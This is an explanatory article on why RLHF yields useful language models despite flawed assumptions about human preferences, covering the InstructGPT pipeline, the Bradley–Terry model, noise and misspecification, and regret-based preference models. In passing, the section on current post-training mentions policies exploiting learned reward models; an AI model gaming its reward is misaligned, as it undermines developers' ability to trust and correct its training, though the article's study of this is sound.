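# Why RLHF produces useful language models although its assumptions about human preferences are wrong

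## The RLHF pipeline and what it assumes about people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers train a scoring model on those choices and adjust the language model until its answers score well. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summaries of text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a general text predictor, into a model that follows instructions.

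RLHF addresses the difficulty of training a language model to give helpful answers when nobody has a formula for one. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It learns a great deal about the world that way, but continuing a web page is a different task from answering a question helpfully. People can often recognise a helpful answer when they see it next to a worse one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch.

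To turn comparisons into a training signal, developers need a theory of how people choose. The one they use is simple and, taken literally, wrong in several respects. Stating precisely why it's surprising that the resulting models are useful requires first explaining how the method works.

### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the version of the pipeline that became standard, along with the InstructGPT models trained with it.

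The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this and the later rating work, and used about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model already behaves roughly like an assistant. It also serves as the reference model, a fixed starting point for the rest of the training.

Reward modelling comes next. Raters, the people who compare answers, rank several answers to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Developers then take a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace its final layer, which would pick the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They train this network, called the reward model, on the comparisons. Its output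 is the learned reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that the developers care about but never observe directly.

The third stage, policy optimization, changes the language model itself. Researchers now call the model the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts in this stage, with no human labels. The raters' preferences affect the policy in this stage only through the scores. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeat the last two stages, but Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the supervised models.

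### From choices to scores

A rater's choice is a yes or a no, and a reward is a number. The link between them is a preference model, a formula for the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another. RLHF normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which, up to a change of scale, also underlies chess ratings. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it gives

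P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each one 50% of the time. If answer A scores one point above answer B, they should choose A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point above C, then A scores two points above C, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

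The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. Ouyang and colleagues set it by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

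Fitting runs the formula backwards. Given a pile of comparisons, each with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the developers look for the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. In practice they minimize the negative log-likelihood

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ],

where E is the average over the dataset. A pair in which the chosen answer already leads by one point contributes 0.31 to the loss. A pair in which it trails by one point contributes 1.31. Training therefore works hardest on the pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

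### From scores to a policy

Maximizing the learned reward without restraint would be reckless, since the reward model is only an estimate. The usual objective sets a price on moving away from the reference model:

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers, and the second is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, averaged over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model has about 2.3β subtracted from its score, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.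 *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It holds the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring replies.

The objective has an exact solution, a reweighted copy of the reference model, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO expresses an answer's score in terms of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the reference model's, and trains the policy directly on the Bradley–Terry loss. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it keeps the same formula for how people choose.

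### Six assumptions

Written out this way, the pipeline takes six things for granted about raters and their judgements.

1. One reward explains the choices. Yet people's preferences sometimes run in a circle, A over B, B over C and C over A, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, trace to different qualities deciding different comparisons, and no list of scores can reproduce a circle.

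2. The noise is logistic, so that a given gap in score always produces the same rate of disagreement. A rater who simply presses the wrong button one time in twenty already breaks this, because no gap, however wide, will lift that rater above 95%.

3. Raters judge the reward inside what they compare, one turn at a time. InstructGPT's training consisted of one prompt, one answer, one score and then the end of the episode, whereas the worth of a clarifying question, say, lies mostly in the turn that follows it.

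4. Developers can pool raters as if they were one person. InstructGPT's raters had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions, and two of them still agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

5. Raters can judge what matters. They had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted, and OpenAI gave up asking them whether an answer was potentially harmful because the question called for too much speculation about how people would use it.

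6. The learned reward stays valid for the answers that training produces. The reward model has mostly seen answers from the supervised model, and policy optimization exists precisely to make the policy write something else.

The fourth assumption is easy to miss because the Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement. For the pair with a one-point gap, two raters whose choices are random, with the model's 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring response, will agree about 61% of the time. The overall figures are the same if 73% of raters firmly prefer that response and the other 27% firmly prefer the alternative. The loss treats the two situations identically, although nobody in the second is making a mistake.

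### Misspecification and two other faults

Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, perhaps because A and C differ in tone and tone takes over that comparison. The formula requires 88% for the last pair. No set of scores fits all three figures, so the fitting procedure compromises: with equally many comparisons of each pair, the best scores predict about 61%, 61% and 72%. A million further comparisons would leave those predictions where they are. This is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed preference model and how people choose, which more data of the same kind does not remove. (The fitted scores do put A, B and C in the right order, which is a first hint that a wrong formula can be good enough.)

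Estimation error comes from having too little data. In ten comparisons of A and B, A might win five times or nine by chance, making the fitted gap between them too small or too large. This error shrinks toward zero as more comparisons are collected.

Optimization failure happens later in the pipeline. Even if the scores are good, the policy may be poor because training stalled or became unstable. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable for this reason. A better theory of choice or a larger dataset would not help here.

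We cannot tell from a finished model's bad answer which fault caused it. The sixth assumption also does not fit neatly under either of the first two faults, because more comparisons of the old answers will do little to improve the reward model's scores for the new ones, but comparisons of the new ones may help. Raheja and Pochhi therefore count it as a separate approximation from the step that turns pairwise choices into scores.

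### The result that needs explaining

The classic evidence that RLHF produces useful models despite these doubtful assumptions is the InstructGPT comparison of 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarizing, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

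The reward model accounts for only part of this improvement. GPT-3 had not gone through supervised fine-tuning either, so the comparison between the small model and the large one measures the effect of the whole pipeline. The researchers also measured the steps separately. A good prompt improved on plain GPT-3, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on the prompt, and training on comparisons improved on the demonstrations. The judges came from the same team whose choices had trained the model. To check whether this mattered, OpenAI hired other raters who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

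The result is more surprising given how often the reward models were wrong. In a test that divided the raters into five groups, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable because raters disagree with one another. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs and the disagreement is spread evenly across pairs, the most any model could match is about 84% of individual choices. If the disagreement is all on pairs that split the raters evenly, that ceiling falls to 73%. The published figures do not show where in this range the true ceiling lies. Training with these imperfect reward models still produced a policy that people clearly preferred.

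### What preference rewards do now

Post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pre-training, has changed a good deal since InstructGPT. The largest change is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the score, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that such a score costs almost nothing, is the same every time, and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit than a learned reward. It recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible. *K2-Think* (2025), from a team in Abu Dhabi, describes a reasoning system trained this way throughout its reinforcement learning stage, on nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. It presents the approach as simpler and cheaper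 than RLHF. When a program compares an answer with a known solution, the score doesn't depend on assumptions about how raters choose.

Much of what people ask of an assistant has no known correct answer, however, and developers still use preference rewards for those tasks. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI combined feedback from fixed rules, another model's critiques, and a reward model trained on human preference annotations in its general training stage. Training such a reward model is the second stage of the InstructGPT pipeline.

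StepFun, another Chinese developer, made the same division in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers score science and engineering problems. For tasks that are hard to check, a reward model that reasons in text compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates its chance of winning. StepFun converts this estimate into a Bradley–Terry win rate and uses it as the reward, so the 1952 formula is still in use, though with a quite different kind of network supplying its inputs. StepFun also penalizes length and gives zero reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims, which suggests that it does not trust the preference score on its own.

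*GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's next report, describes right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science, code and tool use. For everything else, it describes a mixture that includes rules, reward models that score a finished answer, and language models that act as judges. By the company's account, the scoring models give steadier signals and train efficiently but are easier for the policy to exploit, while the judges are harder to exploit but noisier. The scoring models need not be trained on human comparisons, so this report is weaker evidence for classic RLHF than the previous one. Human taste also shapes the model through expert-written answers, which Zhipu AI added to anchor its style after finding that training on model-written text alone makes the output drift towards verbose and formulaic writing.

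DeepSeek has moved furthest from the 2022 recipe. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it abandoned conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy judges responses against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to judge and answer together. DeepSeek claims better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations. Rubrics have become common enough that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats them as a third branch of reinforcement learning for language models, beside human feedback and verifiable rewards, and notes that their results depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

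All these models have openly published weights, and the companies behind the best-known closed assistants may divide the work differently. Among the open developers, the reward model fitted to human comparisons once provided the whole reinforcement learning signal. It now provides only part of it, and DeepSeek has dropped it. Developers who still use the reward model apply it to tasks where quality is a matter of judgement, so they have no answer key to check it against.

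## When a wrong formula for choice still ranks answers correctly

Suppose that every answer to a prompt has one true quality and that all raters are trying to report it. They sometimes pick the worse answer, but their error rate doesn't follow the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This is the mildest way for the model to be wrong, because a single ranking still exists and only the noise differs from the formula. The reward model will then learn the wrong differences in quality between answers. It may also learn the wrong order, depending on the noise and on which answers the raters compared.

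### Order consistency

Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Cubing every score would not change which answer is kept, because the ranking would stay the same.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, build their case on this observation. They call a learned reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two distinct pairs of a prompt and an answer,

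(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

Under this definition, whichever answer is truly better also has the higher score, so the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true one. The definition covers answers to different prompts, which is more than best-of-N sampling requires, because its candidates all answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues conclude that Bradley–Terry is one option among several. Developers don't need to predict accurately how often raters will prefer one answer to another, much as an image classifier can be accurate enough to be useful even when its confidence scores are too high.

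They assume only that a rater's chance of picking the better answer starts at 50% and rises with the gap in quality. The curve can otherwise have any shape. It is logistic if each rater perceives an answer's quality plus a personal bias, and the biases follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. If the biases follow a normal distribution instead, the result is the model that Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Sun and colleagues say the logistic version is preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient.

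### Two kinds of noise

Suppose three answers A, B and C have true qualities 0, 1 and 2, and raters perceive the difference between any two answers with standard normal noise. They will choose B over A about 84% of the time, C over B equally often, and C over A about 97.7% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two 84% preferences each require a score gap of 1.67, which puts C 3.34 above A. But the 97.7% preference requires a gap of 3.76, so no set of scores fits all three percentages.

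With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0, 1.73 and 3.46, which predict win rates of 85%, 85% and 97%. The order is right, but the scale is stretched. Part of the stretch is only a change of units, because the standard logistic curve is wider than the standard normal one. The two steps are still equal only because the example is symmetric. If raters compare A with B and A with C but never B with C, the scores are 0, 1.67 and 3.76, and the step from B to C looks 25% larger than the step from A to B.

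Now suppose raters do follow the logistic curve, but someone flips 20% of the labels at random. A preference with probability p becomes 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. A 73% preference falls to 64%, and the gap that Bradley–Terry infers shrinks from 1 to about 0.57. The gap keeps its sign at any flip rate below half. The table shows the inferred gaps for pairs with wider true gaps, with each pair fitted separately.

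| True gap | Win rate with normal noise | Inferred gap | Win rate with logistic noise and 20% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 1.67 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 98% | 3.76 | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 6.61 | 77% | 1.22 |

Normally distributed noise makes wide gaps between answers' scores look wider than they are, while randomly flipped labels make them look narrower. With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no inferred gap can exceed 1.39. At a true gap of 1, developers then need about three times as many comparisons to be equally sure which answer scores higher.

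If raters compare every pair equally often and there is enough data, this kind of noise cannot change the ranking. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A better answer wins more often against every opponent, so it has more wins in total and gets a higher score.

Uneven comparisons remove that protection. Suppose the noise is normal again and there is a fourth answer, D, with a true quality of 1.9, slightly worse than C. Raters compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D. The fitted reward rises by 1.67 from A to B and by another 1.67 from B to C, which puts C 3.34 above A. D beats A 97.1% of the time, which puts D 3.52 above A. The fitted reward therefore ranks D above C, and more comparisons of the same three pairs would not correct the mistake. This happens for any D with a true quality between about 1.82 and 2, so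 the error in this example only affects answers of nearly equal quality.

In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a public contest between language models, where 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With one comparison per answer, N answers produce only N/2 comparisons, while estimating a separate score for each answer would take on the order of N log N. Most answers are not linked by any chain of comparisons. The reward network connects them through their features, giving a new answer a score close to those of similar answers in its training data.

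For this setting, Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on the Bradley–Terry loss approaches the true differences in reward as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that raters follow the formula and that the true reward varies smoothly with the features, so it addresses sparse data but not raters whose noise departs from the formula. The bound on the error in an estimated difference contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. This factor is about 25 times larger for a 99% preference than for an even one, so pairs of similar quality are more informative about the size of the difference in reward.

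*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows the same weakness. In its example, people choose option A over B 99% of the time, and B over C 2% of the time. Two reward models both reproduce the 2%, but one predicts 99.99% for A over B and the other 98.01%, each off by about one percentage point. The first model's scores then imply that people choose A over C 99.5% of the time, while the second's imply about 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every smooth model based on score differences has this sensitivity as preferences approach certainty, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one would not remove it.

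### How often raters agree

Whether noise in real ratings changes the order of answers depends on how large it is. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, and the raters hired only for evaluation about 77%. They cite 73% agreement among researchers in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries.

If errors are spread evenly across pairs, these figures imply that a rater picks the worse answer 13% to 16% of the time, well below the 50% at which labels carry no information. But agreement rates don't reveal errors that raters share. If raters reliably favour the longer answer, they may agree very often and still rank the answers wrongly.

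### A classifier in place of Bradley–Terry

If only the order of answers matters, developers can use a simpler method. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two examples, labelling the chosen answer a winner and the rejected one a loser. They train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single answer, without showing it the opponent, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates an answer's overall chance of winning instead of its chance of beating a particular other answer, which is what Bradley–Terry estimates.

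In the three-answer example, with normal noise and each pair compared equally often, A wins 9% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 91%. The log-odds are −2.3, 0 and 2.3, so the spacing differs from the previous two but the order is the same. Ranking by win rate works as long as the answers are compared with similar alternatives. An average answer that raters saw only beside terrible ones would look excellent.

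To compare the two methods, Sun and colleagues did more than 12,000 training runs. They used Anthropic's public datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue and three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B), each with and without supervised fine-tuning. The runs covered three ways of choosing answers to compare, six noise levels, four dataset sizes from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and five random seeds. The reward models were a small neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss and two classifiers, one using the same kind of network and the other using LightGBM, a standard package for decision trees.

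The researchers used an existing reward model instead of people to label the data, and treated its scores as the true reward. They added errors to its labels at rates from 5% to 38%, a range they consider realistic for human raters. They then used each reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of 500 answers, and looked up the true reward of the answer it picked.

The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The InstructGPT agreement figures suggest an error rate of 13% to 16%, which would be in the range where the classifiers did better, although the true rate may be quite different.

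These results support the claim that Bradley–Terry is not necessary, but they are limited evidence about non-logistic noise. The simulated raters' errors followed the logistic curve, so the Bradley–Terry model had the correct formula throughout and still performed worse at most noise levels. Its disadvantage must come from something else, such as how the two losses behave with limited, noisy data. The researchers scored every method by best-of-500 selection, so badly distorted spacing between rewards would not have lowered a reward model's score.

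The accompanying theory also doesn't cover realistic noise levels. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with the labels will also mostly agree with the true order, but their proof requires disagreement with fewer than 15% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models disagreed with about 28% of individual choices. A model can still recover the true order from labels that noisy, as the flipped-label example shows.

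### Where the spacing matters

Training against a KL penalty uses the distances between scores as well as their order. The exact solution to the objective in the pipeline's third stage is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The odds of one answer against another are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these differences, so it does no harm that comparisons within a prompt leave the constant undetermined. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, which developers have to tune anyway.

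Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability and β is 1. With the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the policy gives the best answer 67% of the time. With the stretched scores that Bradley–Terry learns from normal noise, it does so 83% of the time. If the raters are logistic and 20% of their labels are flipped, fitting Bradley–Terry to all three pairs gives scores about 0.52 apart, and the policy gives the best answer 51% of the time. All three policies rank the answers correctly, and adjusting β for each would bring their probabilities close together.

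Uneven spacing is harder to repair. If one policy always answers B and another answers A or C with equal probability, both have a true average reward of 1. Under the lopsided scores from earlier, 0, 1.67 and 3.76, the first policy averages 1.67 and the second 1.88. If B's true quality rises to 1.05, the learned reward still ranks all three answers correctly, but it favours the mixture by 1.88 to 1.76 even though the mixture is now worse.

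This trade-off arises because one network answers all prompts and the KL penalty limits how far training can move it. If the learned reward exaggerates the differences in quality between answers to poetry prompts, training will use more of that limited movement on poetry. A developer who could choose the best answer to each prompt separately would not face the trade-off.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, establish exactly how much a reward can change before it ranks some pair of policies differently. Three changes are safe in any combination. One is multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Another, potential shaping, assigns a number to each situation, then adds the discounted number for the situation an action leads to and subtracts the number for the one it leaves. The last moves reward between the possible results of an action while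 keeping its average the same. When an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, these reduce to

r′(x, y) = c · r(x, y) + b(x),

with a single positive c for all prompts and any constant b(x) for each prompt. Every other change alters the ranking of some pair of policies. Order consistency permits far more than this, so it is the right standard for best-of-N sampling and too weak a standard for policy optimization.

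Spacing is also the part of the reward that depends most on the assumed noise. A rater who never makes a mistake reveals which of two answers is better, but not by how much. All the information about spacing comes from how often raters err. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove that, for some choices between two options, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible rewards they have, while the behaviour of a person who errs according to a known noise formula reveals it completely. If the formula is wrong, the inferred spacing will be wrong, but the order can often still be right.

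### How much error a wrong model of people can cause

Most work on the general question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which uses records of how people act, called demonstrations, to infer what they want. It usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

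In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, the first theorem of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) shows that a small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations, and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves as closely to the model as one likes in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. Its squared error is more than half the largest that any two candidate rewards could produce. This does not require unlikely demonstrations, because they consist of the person's most likely actions.

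The construction is adversarial, in that the imagined person departs from the model on the recorded actions and almost nowhere else. In a worked example with one recorded action, the person's tendency to act within a tiny window around that action is a billion times higher than the model predicts, but only if they hold one of a few extreme rewards. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and it's hard to imagine a human bias that would track a dataset so closely.

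Their second theorem gives a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

The average is over the situations the person encounters. The left side is a squared distance, so halving the bound on the distance itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The bound needs two conditions. First, one reward must fit the person's true behaviour better than all others. Second, for both the person and the model, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c as the reward parameters change (strong log-concavity). Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less, raising it further must never make them choose vanilla more. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the second condition.

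Language-model reward models do not meet these conditions. Many settings of a network's weights produce identical scores, so there is no unique best setting. Even for a single score gap, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to below 0.007 at a gap of five. Since c appears in the denominator, the bound becomes very loose for pairs with large score gaps.

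The experiments are encouraging, though limited. Hong and colleagues simulated people who navigated three small grids and either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. They also simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, who misjudged the engines or were still learning. In every case, small differences between the simulated behaviour and the assumed model of it came with small errors in the inferred reward.

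To test this with human data, they collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. They trained a network to imitate this pooled behaviour and treated it as the true human. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the human behaviour, the inferred reward improved. This test was easier than the real problem. The reward had only one unknown number, the position of the landing pad, and the assumed models improved by mixing in the correct one, which a researcher refining a theory of human choice doesn't have.

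Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between two sets of reward numbers. That distance can be huge when the two rewards rank every policy identically, as when one is a thousand times the other, and tiny when they rank policies in opposite order, as with a very small reward and its negative. They add that a unique best-fitting reward rarely exists and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. They instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

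A near-tie shows how both sides can be right. If raters truly prefer A to B 50.1% of the time and a slight bias lowers that to 49.9%, the inferred order reverses. This is the largest possible error on a measure that ignores scale, but a trivial one on Hong and colleagues' measure. The reversal matters little to a developer if raters are nearly indifferent because the answers are nearly equal, but it could matter a lot if they can't see an important difference.

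The earlier paper by Skalse and Abate identifies which wrong models are harmless. The answer depends on the standard for treating two rewards as equivalent, such as having the same best policy or ranking all policies in the same order. A wrong model is harmless by a given standard only if people with one reward behave exactly as the model would predict for an equivalent reward. When raters compare single answers, a mistake about how noisy logistic raters are is harmless even by the stricter standard of ranking all policies in the same order, because it only rescales the reward. Normal noise and random flips fail that standard, because with three or more answers they usually produce win rates that no Bradley–Terry scores can match. The theory excludes data that is impossible under the assumed model, so it doesn't cover the compromise fits in the examples above, which got the order right.

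Larger and more systematic departures from the assumed model make inferences about the reward worse. Chan and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses or convinced that they controlled chance events. An observer who knew the type of irrationality could often infer the reward better than from a perfectly rational person's behaviour, because the biased behaviour varied more with the reward. When the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, the resulting loss far exceeded the differences between types of irrationality. Sometimes the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial guess about the reward.

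In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they never consider a distant one. An observer who assumes the person plans ahead concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. Assuming the right type of bias was often enough to avoid the worst errors, even when its assumed strength was wrong. These findings are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which limits the error when the assumed model of choice is slightly wrong but allows large errors when it is far off.

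An observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging. In simulated grid worlds, the harm depended heavily on the kind of mistake. The median loss was zero for all five kinds studied, and the mean was close to zero for three of them. For the worst kind, the mean loss was 2.06, nine times the next highest. In that case, the simulated person had only poor options but the robot assumed they had rejected better ones, so it could learn the opposite of what they wanted.

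Comparisons of text largely avoid this last problem, because the options are the answers on the rater's screen. They also require less skill than demonstrations, since someone who can't land a spacecraft can still tell a landing from a crash. For both reasons, the pessimistic results about demonstrations may overstate the danger for RLHF. The optimistic results, however, come from problems far smaller than judging open-ended text. Short-sightedness applies more directly to RLHF, because raters judge a conversation one turn at a time.

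## Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions

Raters usually see only part of what matters. In RLHF for chatbots they compare single replies, and in earlier work on simulated robots they compared short clips of movement. The standard preference model assumes that raters add up the reward within each clip. But they may also consider where the behaviour is heading, and prefer a clip because the agent is plainly doing the right thing, even if nothing good has happened yet. In that case the fitted scores don't measure what developers think. Training on them can still produce good behaviour, and a short proof shows why.

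### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, wrote the two possibilities down as formulas. An agent passes through a series of situations, or states. In each state s it takes an action a, collects a reward r(s, a) and moves to another state. A segment is a short stretch of this behaviour. On the usual assumption, raters compare each segment's partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within it:

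partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t).

On the alternative assumption, they compare regret, which is how much the agent's decisions lose against the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t)].

Here V*(s) is the total reward an ideal agent collects from state s onwards, and Q*(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and behaves ideally afterwards. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is the same difference with its sign reversed. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for every worse one.

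Both models use the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is σ(partial return of 1 − partial return of 2) in the first model and σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1) in the second.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one segment the agent takes two steps away from the goal, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. Each step away wastes two moves, the step itself and the one needed to undo it, so the first segment has a regret of 4. The second wastes no moves, so its regret is 0, and the regret model predicts that raters will choose the second segment 98%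 of the time.

The partial return and regret models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket that wins gives a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, and regret measures only the quality of the decision.

### What people's choices show

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or were not paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

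Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every route and check which predicted the choices better. The average loss, measured as in reward modelling, was 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Roughly speaking, the partial return model assigned a 54% probability to the choice a person made, and the regret model 57%. The regret model describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

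In a second check, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is more direct evidence that they considered more than the rewards inside the segment.

Knox and colleagues also fitted rewards to the human choices under each model and computed the best policy for each fitted reward. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models led to near-optimal deliveries every time. With 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The partial return model's results depended on a second batch of comparisons, which they had collected solely to improve those results. Without that batch, it did worse than a van moving at random.

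Nothing in this game happens by chance, which limits what the study can say about outcomes and decisions. When every action has a certain result, regret simplifies to

regret = V*(start) − [partial return + V*(end)].

A rater who cares only about how the segment changes the van's long-run prospects will then make the same choices as one who cares about the quality of its decisions. The study shows that people take the future into account, but it can't show whether they would forgive a good decision that turned out badly.

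### Why mistaking an advantage for a reward can be harmless

Suppose that raters do judge by regret, and a developer fits the standard model anyway. Both preference models have the form

P(rater prefers segment 1) = σ(Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2),

where g is a score for each action. Fitting finds whichever g best explains the choices. If raters judge by partial return, g is the reward r. If they judge by regret, g is the optimal advantage A*. A developer who assumes partial return will call the result a reward in both cases, and train an agent to collect as much of it as possible over time. With an advantage this looks like counting the future twice, since A* already includes everything that follows from an action.

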